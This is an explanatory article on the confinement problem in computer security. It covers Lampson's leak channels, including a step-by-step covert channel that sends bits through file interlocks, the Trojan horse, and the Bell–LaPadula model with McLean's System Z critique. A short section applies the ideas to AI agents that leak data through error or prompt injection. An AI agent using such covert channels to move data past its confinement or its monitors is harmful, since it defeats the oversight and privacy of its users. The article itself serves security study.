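# The confinement problem in computer security and its bearing on AI agents

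## What is the confinement problem?

The confinement problem is how to run an untrusted program on sensitive data without letting the program pass the data to anyone else. The name comes from Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), a three-page paper from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The problem concerns software that is already running on a computer with somebody's permission, unlike the more familiar problem of keeping intruders out. Computer scientists have partial solutions, some of them very good. Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013) reviewed forty years of work in *The Confinement Problem* and judged the problem far from solved.

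### A borrowed tax program

Suppose it is 1973 and an employee keeps a year's income records in a file on their employer's computer. A stranger who uses the same machine has written a program that works out tax returns and has made it available to others. The employee has never seen the code and may never see it, since the author may want to sell the program and so keep its workings private. The employee starts the program, which reads the income file and prints a correct return. While it runs, the program has all of the employee's permissions, because a program on such a machine runs on behalf of whoever started it.

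The borrower and the stranger are on the same machine because of time-sharing. As Ware (1970) explained in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, the central processor works briefly on each user's job in turn, resuming each where it left off, so quickly that users rarely notice they are getting only a fraction of the machine. Older computers mostly finished one job before starting the next, so between jobs the operators could clear the memory and put sensitive tapes in a safe. A time-shared machine has no such gap, so it relies on the operating system to keep users' data separate.

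*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out the terms people still use to describe that separation. A subject is a running process that requests access to an object, which is a file or other container. A matrix with a row for each subject and a column for each object can show who may do what. In practice, many systems store the matrix by column, attaching to each file an access list that names those who may use it. For the tax program, part of the matrix might look like this.

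| | Borrower's income records | Tax program | Author's notes file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes acting for the borrower | read, write | execute | write |
| Processes acting for the author | nothing | read, write, execute | read, write |

The only odd entry is the borrower's right to write in the author's notes file. The author granted that right, and may grant it to anyone because the file is the author's.

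Some component of the system has to compare each request with the matrix, and Anderson called it the reference monitor. The report required that it be tamper-proof, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. Commercial systems of the time fell far short of these requirements. Anderson's example was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell machines. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system as a whole could not qualify as the monitor either, because it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, too large to test completely.

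The reference monitor is part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. Designers want to keep the tax program outside it. Gligor (1993), in the US government handbook *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, treats running untrusted applications on a trusted base, without undue loss of security, as a main principle of the approach. The alternative is to inspect every editor and accounts package as closely as the operating system, which Gligor considered impractical.

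### The Trojan horse

Now suppose that the tax program does one thing more than its author advertised. The sequence runs as follows.

1. The borrower starts the program, and the system creates a process that acts for the borrower.
2. The process asks to read the income records. The matrix allows it, and the program could not work out the tax otherwise.
3. The process calculates the return and prints it.
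4. The process asks to write to the author's notes file. The matrix allows this too, and the process copies the income records into the file.
5. Some days later the author opens the notes file, as its owner may, and reads the borrower's income.

The author still has no right to open the income records and has never tried to. The reference monitor checked every request and decided each one correctly. But the matrix only specifies who may open which container, not where the contents may go once a process has read them.

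A program of this kind is a Trojan horse, which does its advertised job but also uses its user's permissions to do something the user did not want. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, credits the idea to Daniel J. Edwards of the National Security Agency, a member of the study's panel. In that account, a text editor was the ideal Trojan horse because it has to open its users' files anyway and can copy them elsewhere at the same time.

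The same appendix lists other ways to defeat the systems of the day. One was to ask for a large block of memory and read what the previous user had left in it. Another was to give the operating system an address that it failed to check. Each depends on a mistake or shortcut that the system's programmers could, in principle, fix. The tax program would work even on a system with no such flaws. Anderson required a secure system to let a program make only those references that its user was authorised to make, whether or not the user had written the program. A system could fully meet that requirement and the income records would still reach the program's author.

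The weakness is in the monitor's policy, discretionary access control, which lets owners decide who may use their data. A program that runs with an owner's permissions can make those decisions too. If the tax program had been unable to write to the notes file, it could have added the author's name to the access list of the income records, because the borrower was entitled to do that. The operating system could not have identified the request as illegitimate, because the system calls would be the same if the borrower wanted to share the records with an accountant. Gligor concludes more generally that under discretionary rules a system cannot determine whether a program acting for a user is releasing information legitimately, and that although designers can restrict such programs, the only general remedy is rules that do not leave the decision to the user.

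The obvious defense is to run only programs from people one trusts, but this gives up what made the shared computer useful to the borrower, who cannot write a tax program and needs someone else's. Anderson wrote that the attack succeeds only where control over what gets installed is lax, but added that it was lax on too many systems, including some where security appeared to matter a great deal. Later experience did not strengthen the case for this defense. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) returned to a security evaluation of Multics, a time-sharing system more secure than its contemporaries. They thought the individual flaws the evaluation found were considerably less important than its demonstration that malicious software, including Trojan horses, could subvert the system's protection.

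### Rules that the owner cannot change

Under mandatory access control, the system enforces access rules that neither owners nor their programs can change. In the military version, every subject and object has a label that gives its security level. The usual levels, from highest to lowest, are Top Secret, Secret, Confidential and Unclassified. A person's level is their clearance, and a file's level is its classification. A label can also include topic categories, so that a Secret clearance for logistics does not give access to Secret files on satellites.

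In the tax example, the income records would have a high label and the program author's notes file a low one. The tax program must run at the high level to read the records. If it then tries to write to the notes file, the system refuses, because information would move from high to low. This prohibition is the star-property of the Bell–LaPadula model. It applies even though the file's access list lets everyone write to it, and the program cannot relabel either file. The protection does not depend on the author being honest or on anyone having read the code. Gligor therefore describes the role of such policies as confining programs that contain Trojan horses, and leaves discretionary control to keep users out of one another's files where the software is benign.

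Mandatory rules of this kind give coarser protection than the borrower wanted. They keep information among people with the right clearance, whereas confinement, as Lampson posed it, is meant to keep it with the caller. If the stranger also holds a high clearance and keeps a file at that level that the borrower's processes may write to, the copy still succeeds. Giving the borrower a separate category partly fixes this but adds administrative work. It is harder to stop a program that may not write to a file from affecting things other people can observe, such as how heavily loaded the machine is. Lampson's paper is known mostly for its list of such paths.

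### Two ways to injure a customer

Lampson called the borrower the customer and the borrowed program the service. He assumed that ordinary access controls worked, so the service could access only what the customer had given it. The service could still fail to perform as advertised, or it could leak, meaning it sends the customer's input to the service's owner.

He then pointed out that a service that performs badly leaves evidence, while one that leaks data usually does not. This difference accounts for much of the later interest in leaks. If the tax program gets the sum wrong, the borrower can check the printed return by hand and ask the program's author for compensation. If the program leaks a copy of the borrower's income records, the return is still correct and the original records are unchanged, so the borrower may never find out.

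The usual remedies for bad workmanship depend on the customer noticing a problem. They do little against leaks, which can go unnoticed, so protection has to work in advance. Lampson saw no general technical solution to bad performance short of certifying the program, that is, establishing beforehand that it does what it should. He thought there was some hope of preventing leaks, because a safeguard against them need not involve understanding the program. He aimed to confine an arbitrary program so that it could not leak, even if confinement stopped it from working. He expected that some programs would be caught trying to leak.

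*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that appeared soon afterwards, also takes the borrower's point of view. Its glossary defines confinement as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. Both definitions cover only leaks. Many people who run untrusted programs also want to limit what the programs may change or trigger. This wider aim of keeping a program within its mandate requires methods that are partly separate from those for preventing leaks.

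### The military's reasons

The US Department of Defense was the organisation most troubled by silent leaks. It was buying time-shared computers faster than it could assess their security. In 1967 its Advanced Research Projects Agency set up a task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation. The task force reported in February 1970, and the department kept the report classified as Confidential until 1975. The information in it was already available in good technical libraries, but the department classified it as a precaution because readers might mistake it for policy, given its official contributors.

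The covering memorandum to the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), which the public reissue of Ware's report left out, states the conclusions most bluntly. The technology of the day could protect a closed system, in which cleared users worked at guarded terminals over protected lines, but not an open one, with uncleared users at unprotected terminals. The memorandum also notes that the security directives then in force prohibited resource-sharing machines altogether, and it recommends changing the rules so that people could gain some experience with such machines. In the body of the report, Ware ranked systems by how much programming they let a user do, from fixed queries to full freedom to write new languages and compilers. Systems that allowed more programming were harder to secure.

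Two years later the Air Force commissioned the study that Anderson wrote up. It increasingly needed to let people with different clearances use one machine, but had none it could trust for this. The workarounds were to buy separate computers or to clear every user for the most secret item on the system. Anderson estimated that a proper solution might cut the Air Force's cost of running classified computing by 20 to 40 per cent.

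The study's main contribution was to identify the threat correctly. Until then, computer security had meant a barrier around the machine and its users. The malicious user Anderson describes is already inside that barrier, with a valid account and the right to run programs. Anderson reports that people who suggested an enemy agent among the users were often called paranoid, but argues that this threat was the reason people kept secret and less secret work on separate machines. Teams of testers had been trying to break into commercial operating systems, including some that vendors had modified for security, and Anderson knew of no team that had failed. Anderson added that a failed attempt would have proved little, because testers cannot show that no flaws remain.

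Lampson submitted his paper in July 1972, while the Air Force panel was still at work, and his paper and the panel's report start from opposite assumptions. Lampson wrote that people knew well enough how to control access, and he asked what problems remained. Anderson found that no commercial system controlled access reliably. Lampson was probably right about the principles and Anderson about the products. Designers had to build a working monitor before the subtler leaks became the weakest point, and building one did not remove those leaks.

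### The question about AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over many steps, using tools such as a file system, a web browser or a mail account. Like the tax program, it commonly works on its user's data with its user's permissions, but no programmer has written out its steps in advance.

An agent can therefore leak information even if its author is honest, either through its own error or because a stranger has planted instructions in something it reads, which is known as prompt injection. An agent is also of little use without the access and outgoing connections that make a leak possible. How far can the methods that computer security developed for borrowed programs stop an agent from passing on what it reads, and keep it within its mandate, while leaving it enough freedom to be useful?

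## What did Lampson's 1973 note show?

Lampson's note showed that a program that has read someone's data can leak it through almost anything the program affects, including parts of the machine not meant to carry information. The note also gives rules for preventing this, some of which take a lot of computing resources to enforce.

In the tax example, the customer is the borrower, the service is the tax program and its owner is the program's author. The owner can run other programs on the same machine, sometimes while the service is working. The service also needs protection from the customer, who might try to copy a proprietary program or read its private data, but Lampson set that problem aside.

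### Seven ways to leak

Lampson listed seven leaks and numbered them from 0 to 6.

0. The service remembers the data after the customer's call ends, and returns it when the owner next calls the service.
1. The service writes the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory, and the owner collects it at leisure.
2. The service creates a temporary file and gives its owner access. The owner keeps checking whether the file exists, and reads it before the service finishes and the file disappears.
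3. The service sends a message to one of its owner's processes, using the system's ordinary message facility.
4. The service encodes the data in the bill for its work.
5. The service opens and closes files that its owner can also use, and the owner's program detects which ones are in use.
6. The service varies how heavily it loads the machine, and the owner's program, running at the same time, detects the change in performance.

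A system cannot ban everything on this list. Programs need temporary files, for example, and Lampson thought it unreasonable to forbid them. The owner also has to receive a copy of the bill. If the tax program may charge any whole number of cents from $10.00 to $20.23, there are 1,024 possible bills, enough to encode ten bits of the customer's data. Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more drastic measures. If the owner pays for the computing resources, the service can also encode information in the amount of processor time it uses. Charging the customer for the resources avoids this.

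The service can produce leak 6 by varying its ratio of computing to input and output, or its rate of paging, which is the movement of blocks of memory to and from the disk. The channel is noisy because other users also affect the machine's performance. But the service can repeat each bit many times or use a more efficient code, and information theory shows that the message will get through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the service has any effect on performance at all.

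### Sending one bit with three files

Leak 5 is the least obvious of the seven. Lampson credited it and leak 6 to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. Many systems have an interlock that prevents one program from reading a file while another is writing to it, since the reader might otherwise get a half-finished version. An attempt to open a file that is already in use fails, so a program can detect whether somebody has the file open, which is one bit of information.

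The service needs only permission to read some files that its owner can write to. This permission would seem reasonable for the tax program, because its author might keep the current tax rates in such files. An open file stands for "true" and a closed one for "false". A program sets a file to true by trying to open it until it succeeds, and to false by closing it. The other program tests the file by trying to open it. If the attempt fails, the value is true. If it succeeds, the value is false, and the tester immediately closes the file.

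The two programs use three files. The first, `data`, holds the bit. The service opens `sendclock` to signal that a bit is ready, and the owner's program opens `receiveclock` to acknowledge it. All three start closed, and the service has a 1 to send.

| Step | What happens | `data` | `sendclock` | `receiveclock` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The service opens `data` | open | closed | closed |
| 2 | The service opens `sendclock` | open | open | closed |
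| 3 | The owner's program finds `sendclock` open, tests `data` and records a 1 | open | open | closed |
| 4 | The owner's program opens `receiveclock` | open | open | open |
| 5 | The service finds `receiveclock` open and closes `sendclock` | open | closed | open |
| 6 | The owner's program finds `sendclock` closed and closes `receiveclock` | open | closed | closed |
| 7 | The service finds `receiveclock` closed and can send the next bit | open | closed | closed |

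To send a 0, the service makes sure that `data` is closed in step 1, and the other steps are the same. A time-shared machine runs each program in short bursts, so without the two clock files the owner's program could not tell two 1s in a row from a single 1 that it had tested twice. The clock files let the exchange work at any speed, and neither program needs to know the time.

An income of up to 65,535 dollars fits into sixteen bits, so sixteen rounds are enough to send it. The contents of the three files never change, and the service never requests write access to anything.

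### The rules and what they cost

Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. This deals with leak 0, and he thought the rule was easy to enforce in most existing systems. In the programming language ALGOL, for instance, a procedure is memoryless if it uses no global variables and no "own" variables, which keep their values between calls. A memoryless program is somewhat less convenient to use. A tax program, for example, cannot look up last year's return, so the borrower has to supply it again.

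If a program cannot keep information from one call to the next, total isolation is enough to confine it. Total isolation means that the program makes no calls on any other program. Lampson called this rule "quite impractical". He counted any transfer of control that the program causes as a call, so the rule forbids all requests to the supervisor (his term for the operating system). He could not make an exception for requests that look innocent, because even opening a file to read it can leak information. A program that requests nothing still causes the supervisor to act when it needs a block of memory from the disk or uses up its turn on the processor. Crowell and colleagues conclude that a totally isolated process would output no results and use no processor, storage or network.

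The transitivity rule is less strict. It lets a confined program call other programs only if they are trusted or also confined. A system can confine any program while it runs, except the supervisor, so a confined tax program could safely call a borrowed sorting routine if the system confined the routine too. The customer has to trust the supervisor not to leak the data or help a confined program leak them. The rule allows useful work, but it makes the customer's secrets depend on the supervisor, and Lampson admitted that a trustworthy one was hard to write.

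Masking deals with the bill and the load on the machine. A confined program must let its caller determine everything it puts into these channels. (Crowell and colleagues say the caller can "distinguish" the inputs, a much weaker requirement.) Lampson acknowledged that it seems absurd for customers to set their own bills, but he pointed out that industrial purchasing already works this way. The vendor publishes a specification from which the customer, or a trusted intermediary, can calculate the price, and the vendor may refuse the order. The service's owner loses some freedom in pricing, since the service can no longer charge extra for complications it finds in the customer's records.

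Under Lampson's enforcement rule, the supervisor must make sure that the load a program puts on the machine matches what the caller specified. Suppose the caller specifies ten seconds of processor time and 200 disk references, spread evenly. If the program needs only six seconds and 150 references, the supervisor has to use up the other four seconds and make fifty unnecessary references, so that an observer sees the same load whatever the income records contain. Lampson considered this conceptually straightforward but potentially resource-intensive.

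Lampson proposed a less demanding alternative, in which the customer accepts some leakage and limits the capacity of the covert channels, the highest rate at which they can carry information without error. At one bit per second, the sixteen-bit income figure would take sixteen seconds to leak. Lampson did not explain how to measure the capacity or how much leakage a customer should tolerate.

### Three classes of channel

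Lampson divided the leaks into three classes. Storage channels use anything the supervisor stores that the service can change and an unconfined program can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the service's effect on the system load.

Later writers kept the word "covert" but widened its meaning. *Time Protection* (2018), a paper on operating systems, cites Lampson for the definition of a covert channel as a flow through a mechanism not intended for transferring information, then divides covert channels into storage and timing channels. Programs can exploit a timing channel only if they have a common notion of time. Crowell and colleagues report that Kemmerer made a similar division, calling a channel overt if it uses objects meant to hold data, such as files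 and buffers, and covert if it uses other things, such as file locks. They also report Wray's objection that a single channel can have aspects of both storage and timing.

| Leak | Lampson's class | Usual class today |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3: memory, files and messages | storage | overt |
| 4: the bill | legitimate | legitimate |
| 5: file interlocks | storage | covert (storage) |
| 6: system load | covert | covert (timing) |

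The interlocks are the confusing case because nobody intended them to transfer information, so they could have counted as covert under Lampson's definition. He classed them as storage because the supervisor keeps a record of which files are open, and he thought supervisors could protect their storage in fairly straightforward ways. If somebody tries to write to a file that a confined program is reading, the supervisor can make a copy for the confined program to go on reading. The write request then succeeds as usual, so the owner's program gets no information from it. Identifying every kind of storage that a supervisor maintains is harder.

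### Did Lampson think confinement was impossible?

Lampson's 1973 note explained why a trustworthy supervisor is hard to write, but stated that the rest of the note "argues that it is possible". He reasoned that the number of channels was surprisingly large but finite, so a designer could list them all and block each one. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026), a paper from the University of Oxford, gives a more pessimistic account, saying that Lampson suspected guaranteed confinement might be "routinely impossible" in systems of even moderate complexity.

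Lampson thought there was unlikely to be "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. His examples covered every kind of leak he could think of, and he treated them as complete for the sake of what he called a plausibility argument. The Oxford paper's reading is defensible if a guarantee means a proof, because a proof would need a complete list of channels. But a supervisor might block every channel without anyone being able to show that it did. Lampson therefore left designers with a reason to look for better ways of finding channels, which an impossibility result would not have given them.

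### Lipner and the problem of time

Steven Lipner of the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, replied in 1975 with *Comment on the Confinement Problem*. He dealt first with storage, including retained variables, files, messages and interlocks. He proposed proving that the operating system prevented borrowed programs from writing to storage in violation of a formal policy. That policy could be the star-property, which forbids writing to a lower security level.

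Lipner thought another rule, the high-water mark, would work equally well. It gives each new file the level of the most secret data its creator has read. Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, replied that this rule could itself leak information. If programs at lower levels can detect that new files exist, a confined program can send them a ten-bit number by creating that many files.

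Lipner wrote that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with minimal effect on efficiency, but that closing the channel Lampson had called covert seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Hook's 2007 lecture slides, *Confinement*).

The covert channel depends on the receiver's ability to measure time. Suppose the owner's program repeats a fixed calculation that takes one second when the service is idle and two seconds when it is busy. The service sends a 0 by idling and a 1 by computing, and the owner's program reads the bits by timing its calculation. Lipner proposed giving each program a virtual time that depends only on the program's own activities. The calculation would then appear to take one second however busy the service was, so the owner's program could not tell a 1 from a 0.

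Replacing the system clock is not enough to achieve this, because programs can measure time in other ways. *Plugging Side-Channel Leaks with Timing Information Flow Control* (2012), which describes a later technique related to virtual time, notes that a program can compare the speeds of its threads, the parts of a program that run in parallel. The paper proposes a system that makes execution deterministic, so that processes can tell the time only through inputs that the system controls.

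Lipner was unsure that virtual time would work, because users can also sense time outside the system. The owner could sit at a terminal with a wristwatch and read a two-second wait for the result as a 1, whatever the program's own clock showed. To prevent this, the supervisor would have to make the real delay independent of what other programs are doing. On Multics, according to the website Multicians, the scheduler would have had to reserve time slots for higher-level work and stay idle when that work did not need them. This would have conflicted with the purpose of time-sharing, which was to give one user's unused time to another.

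Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels*, another set of slides, gives Lipner's conclusion that closing the covert channels was at least very difficult, and might well be impossible where programs share physical resources. His conclusion is closer to the claim that the Oxford paper attributes to Lampson, although it applies only to covert channels in Lampson's narrow sense. More than forty years later, *Time Protection* still described proving that a non-trivial system has no timing channels as beyond the formal methods of the day.

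## What does the Bell–LaPadula model enforce, and what does its proof leave out?

The Bell–LaPadula model restricts which files a process may have open at the same time, using security levels that neither owners nor their programs can override. The restrictions stop the tax program from copying the borrower's income records into a less secret file. The model's accompanying theorem shows that a system will always obey the restrictions if it starts out obeying them and no operation breaks them. The theorem does not show that such a system is secure. In 1986 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described a system that obeys all the restrictions but gives everybody access to everything.

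Lipner's plan for confinement was to prove that an operating system followed a formal policy, and the star-property was one of his two candidates for that policy. It comes from work that D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula did at MITRE for the Air Force between 1972 and 1976. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave a general mathematical description of a computer system and a first result about its security. The Air Force wanted a mathematical approach because testing had gone badly. Roger Schell, the officer who commissioned Anderson's study, said he had seen people spend millions of dollars on securing systems "to no real avail" (quoted in MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). Schell argued that with a model, an evaluator would only have to check that the system implemented the model correctly, rather than think of every possible attack.

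### Levels and dominance

A security level consists of a rank, such as Secret, and a set of topic categories, which may be empty. One level dominates another if its rank is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's:

(r₁, C₁) dominates (r₂, C₂) if and only if r₁ ≥ r₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂.

The level (Secret, {logistics, satellites}) dominates (Confidential, {logistics}), and every level dominates itself. For some pairs, neither level dominates the other. A Top Secret clearance for satellites does not cover a Confidential file on logistics, because it lacks the logistics category, and a Confidential clearance for logistics does not cover a Top Secret file on satellites.

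### Three properties of a secure state

The model describes a computer as moving from one state to the next. Three parts of a state matter here: the set of current accesses, b; the access matrix, M; and the assignment of levels. An entry (s, o, x) in b means that subject s has object o open in mode x. Each object has a classification, level(o). Each subject has a clearance, clearance(s), and a current level, current(s), which its clearance must dominate. Because the current level can be lower than the clearance, somebody with a Top Secret clearance can work at the Unclassified level to write an unclassified letter.

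The Bell–LaPadula model has four main modes of access. "Append" lets a process change an object without seeing its contents, and "write" lets it both see and change them. *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (McLean, 1985) sets out the model's conditions in notation close to the original.

| Mode | Sees contents | Changes contents | Simple-security property | Star-property |
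|---|---|---|---|---|
| execute | no | no | no condition | no condition |
| read | yes | no | clearance(s) dominates level(o) | current(s) dominates level(o) |
| append | no | yes | no condition | level(o) dominates current(s) |
| write | yes | yes | clearance(s) dominates level(o) | current(s) = level(o) |

The condition for writing follows from the two above it. If a process both sees and changes a file, the process's level must dominate the file's and the file's level must dominate the process's, which is possible only if the two levels are equal.

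The third property, discretionary security, requires the matrix to permit every current access, so if (s, o, x) is in b, then x must be in M[s, o]. Owners can therefore still decide who may access their objects, but only within the limits of the security levels. A state is secure if all three properties hold.

The star-property also has an older wording that does not mention the subject's own level. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2008) give the version in Bell and LaPadula's 1976 report: if a subject can observe one object and alter another at the same time, the second object's level must dominate the first's. The conditions in the table guarantee this because the subject's current level dominates the level of anything it reads and is dominated by the level of anything it alters.

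### The Trojan horse again

Suppose the income records are labeled (Secret, {payroll}) and the program author's notes file is labeled (Unclassified, { }). As before, the author has given everyone permission to write to the notes file.

1. The borrower logs in at (Secret, {payroll}) and starts the tax program. The new process has that current level.
2. The process asks to read the income records. The levels are equal and the matrix allows it, so the system adds the access to b.
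3. The process asks to append to the notes file. The matrix allows this too, but the file's level does not dominate the process's current level. The system refuses, and b stays as it was.
4. The process adds the author's name to the access list of the income records, which the borrower is entitled to do. The matrix changes, but the author has no Secret clearance, so any attempt to read the records violates the simple-security property.

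Step 3 has the same form as a transition in UC Davis's *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026), in which the system denies a subject at (High, {All}) its request to write to an object at (Low, {All}), and the state does not change. If the tax program started at the Unclassified level instead, it could write to the notes file but could not open the income records.

Multicians points out that a cleared spy can always memorise a secret and type it into an unclassified file, so forbidding write-downs mainly protects honest users from the programs they run. Another way to protect them, the same page proposes, is to let them run a program at the Secret level only after somebody has examined it for Trojan horses. That would bring back the work of inspecting every borrowed program, which mandatory control was meant to avoid.

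The properties have a gap because b lists only the files that are open now. Suppose the tax program reads the income records, closes them, lowers its current level to Unclassified and then opens the notes file. It never has both files open at once, so every state passes. McLean discussed this problem in 1987 and credited the point to Debbie Cooper. If processes have no memory, the star-property is too strict, since a process could not copy what it had read earlier, but if they do have memory, letting them lower their level freely is dangerous. McLean could make sense of only one interpretation, in which a process keeps what it has read in memory until its current level changes, and then loses it. An implementer who lets a process lower its level therefore has to erase its memory when it does so, although none of the three properties requires this.

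At the end of the informal note on Lipner's paper, Saltzer suggested in 1975 that the star-property be called the "confinement property". Saltzer's reason was that it solved the confinement problem for storage channels whenever it was in force, and nobody had yet demonstrated another condition that did. The old name survived and is probably better, because Lampson wanted information to stay with the caller, and the property does not ensure that. It also covers only what the designer has listed as an object, so a system can satisfy it and still leak through something like a shared disk quota.

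### What the theorem proves

The three properties describe a single state, but a running system passes through more states than anyone can inspect. The Basic Security Theorem reduces the task to checking the starting state and each kind of operation.

Let b and f be the accesses and levels before an operation, and b* and f* those after it. The operation must meet two conditions for the simple-security property and two similar ones for each of the other properties.

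- Every access that is in b* but not in b satisfies the property under the new levels, f*.
- Every access in b that would violate the property under f* is gone from b*.

The proof is by induction. Suppose a state is secure and the system performs an operation that meets the conditions. Any new access in the next state satisfies the first condition, and the second condition removes any existing access that would break the property. The next state is therefore secure, and by the same argument so is every state the system can reach from a secure start.

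The theorem also holds in the other direction. If all the states are secure, the starting state must have been secure and the operations must have met the conditions. This half was false as printed in the 1976 report because the definition of a secure system did not cover the starting state. McLean pointed out the error, and Bell agreed that it was real but not devastating.

Bell and LaPadula wrote that the importance of the result "should not be underestimated". Others went further. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote Schell telling an Air Force audience in 1979 that a kernel which followed the model was penetration-proof, even against attacks that its designers had never contemplated. (A kernel here is the small part of an operating system that enforces the security rules.)

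McLean's 1985 paper tests how much of this confidence the theorem can support. It replaces the star-property with roughly its reverse, under which a subject may write to an object only if the subject's current level dominates the object's. A Secret process could then copy its data to an unclassified file or, in McLean's example, to the *Washington Post*. The paper proves a Basic Security Theorem for this new model by the same induction. The proof would work for any condition on states, sensible or not, because it doesn't depend on what the condition is.

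McLean concluded that the theorem was too trivial to justify trust in the model, and that people had confused it with the much harder task of proving that a real system meets a definition of security. McLean accepted that Bell and LaPadula wanted only to show that security can be checked one step at a time. That result is useful to a designer, but it doesn't show whether the model's properties are the right ones.

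### System Z

McLean presented System Z in June 1986 on an Arpanet mailing list, the *Computer Security Forum*, and the replies ran until December. The published version is in McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*. System Z starts in a secure state and has only one operation. When a subject requests any kind of access to an object, the system does three things:

1. It lowers every subject and every object to the lowest possible level.
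2. It enters the permission in the access matrix.
3. It grants the request and records the access in b.

Suppose that the author of the tax program, working at the Unclassified level, asks to read the borrower's income records.

| | Before the request | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the income records | (Secret, {payroll}) | (Unclassified, { }) |
| Level of the author's process | (Unclassified, { }) | (Unclassified, { }) |
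| Matrix entry for the author and the records | nothing | read |
| Author's current access to the records | none | read |

The author has now read the borrower's income without needing a Trojan horse, and the new state is secure by all three properties. The author's clearance dominates the level of the records because the two are now equal. For the same reason, every access in b satisfies the star-property, whatever its mode and even if it predates the request. The matrix permits the new access because the system has just changed the matrix. The operation meets the conditions of the Basic Security Theorem, so every later state is secure too.

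McLean concluded that the Bell–LaPadula definition of a secure system was inadequate, and that any definition based only on secure states must fail in a similar way. A definition must therefore also say which changes of state are secure. A definition based only on changes would fail too, because the system has to start in an acceptable state. McLean suspected that there might be no single concept of security, only a family of related ones, and recommended working out what each application needed.

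The 1987 paper defines a secure change. Roughly, an operation may grant an access or change a level, but not both, and a new level must not conflict with any access already in progress. This rules out System Z, which changes levels and grants an access in one step, but still allows a program to do the same in separate steps. The program could lower the label of the income records while nobody had them open, and its author could open them later. McLean acknowledged this, calling the treatment of levels in both definitions "all too cavalier".

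The example mattered outside mathematics because the US Defense Department's 1983 evaluation criteria, usually known as the Orange Book, all but required vendors of the most secure products to use a model of this type. McLean quotes the criteria as stating that the star-property was enough to stop Trojan horses from compromising information, which is false if System Z satisfies the star-property.

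### Bell's defence

Bell (1988), in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security*, answered that McLean had misunderstood what kind of thing the model was. Newton's theory of gravitation leaves out nuclear forces, and nobody calls it inadequate for that. Similarly, Bell and LaPadula had defined "secure" to cover three aspects of what people ordinarily mean by security, and acknowledged in 1976 that there were others. System Z is secure under that definition, and anyone who finds this counterintuitive can add a requirement to the definition.

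Bell compared the dispute to a choice between definitions of the greatest common divisor. Under the first, 0, 2 and −2 are all greatest common divisors of 4 and 6. A second allows only 2 and −2, and a third only 2. Bell saw no reason to call any of them unsound. The comparison helps Bell less than it seems to, because a programmer who used the first definition to simplify 4/6 could divide by zero, and would have good reason to call the definition inadequate for the job.

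Bell also argued that a system might legitimately need an operation like System Z's. (Bell's version lowers the labels of all objects but not subjects' clearances, which doesn't affect the argument.) For example, a computer at a forward observation post might overwrite all its files and then mark them Unclassified if the enemy is about to capture it. Bell wrote that numerous accredited systems had such a function, so a model that prohibited mass downgrading would wrongly rule them out.

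This is a good reason not to ban the operation outright. But the field computer is safe only because it erases the files first, and Bell notes that the model represents this overwriting as ordinary writing. The field computer and System Z therefore look the same in the model. Bell would leave it to the modeller, the person who describes the design in the model's terms, to tell them apart. In Bell's example, the modeller finds the operation odd and asks the designer whether it was intended. That is sensible engineering practice, but the assurance then comes from the judgement of these two people and not from the proof.

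Bell was right that McLean claimed too much on one point, since a single example cannot show that every definition of security based on states must fail. But McLean's reasoning does extend to any definition whose states record only current levels and accesses. Because some computers hold nothing secret, such a definition has to accept a state in which everything is unclassified and open to all, and System Z jumps to that state. A definition could avoid this by including history in the state, for instance each file's original level. Noninterference, which other researchers had proposed in 1982, instead compares whole runs of a system.

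McLean was right that certifying that a system satisfied the three properties did not, on its own, show that the system kept secrets. For a buyer or an evaluator, that is the more important point. Bell was right that the model could still be useful to people who knew its limits, and that the missing requirement had a name.

### Tranquility

The missing requirement is tranquility, which Bell divided into two forms. Under strong tranquility, the levels of objects never change after the starting state. Under weak tranquility, they change only at the explicit request of a subject authorized to change them. Strong tranquility rules out System Z completely, and weak tranquility rules it out as long as ordinary users lack the authority to downgrade files.

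McLean had considered this answer and rejected it, because tranquility was not in the 1976 report and that report's rule 11 violated it. Bell replied that tranquility was in the first report, from 1973. Each was correct about the report he cited. The introduction to the 1976 report, reproduced in IEEE Computer Society's *Paper Keywords and Abstracts/Introductions*, states that the rules were the substantive difference from the earlier versions, because Bell and LaPadula had adapted them to the design of a secure Multics. Bell accepted that the rules for changing an object's level met only the weak form of tranquility.

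They had good reason to give up the strong form. Secrets go out of date, and an organisation needs a means of declassification, the deliberate and authorised release of information to a lower level. Levels also need to go up. Ware's task force had noticed that a figure for a weapon's range might be more sensitive than the data a program had used to calculate it. McLean thought any model that prohibited such changes would be too confining to be practical.

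Weak tranquility can undermine confinement because, if the borrower is entitled to declassify files, a Trojan horse can request declassification on the borrower's behalf, just as it could change an access list. A system can reduce this risk by accepting such requests only from a trusted program that asks the borrower directly.

### The high-water mark

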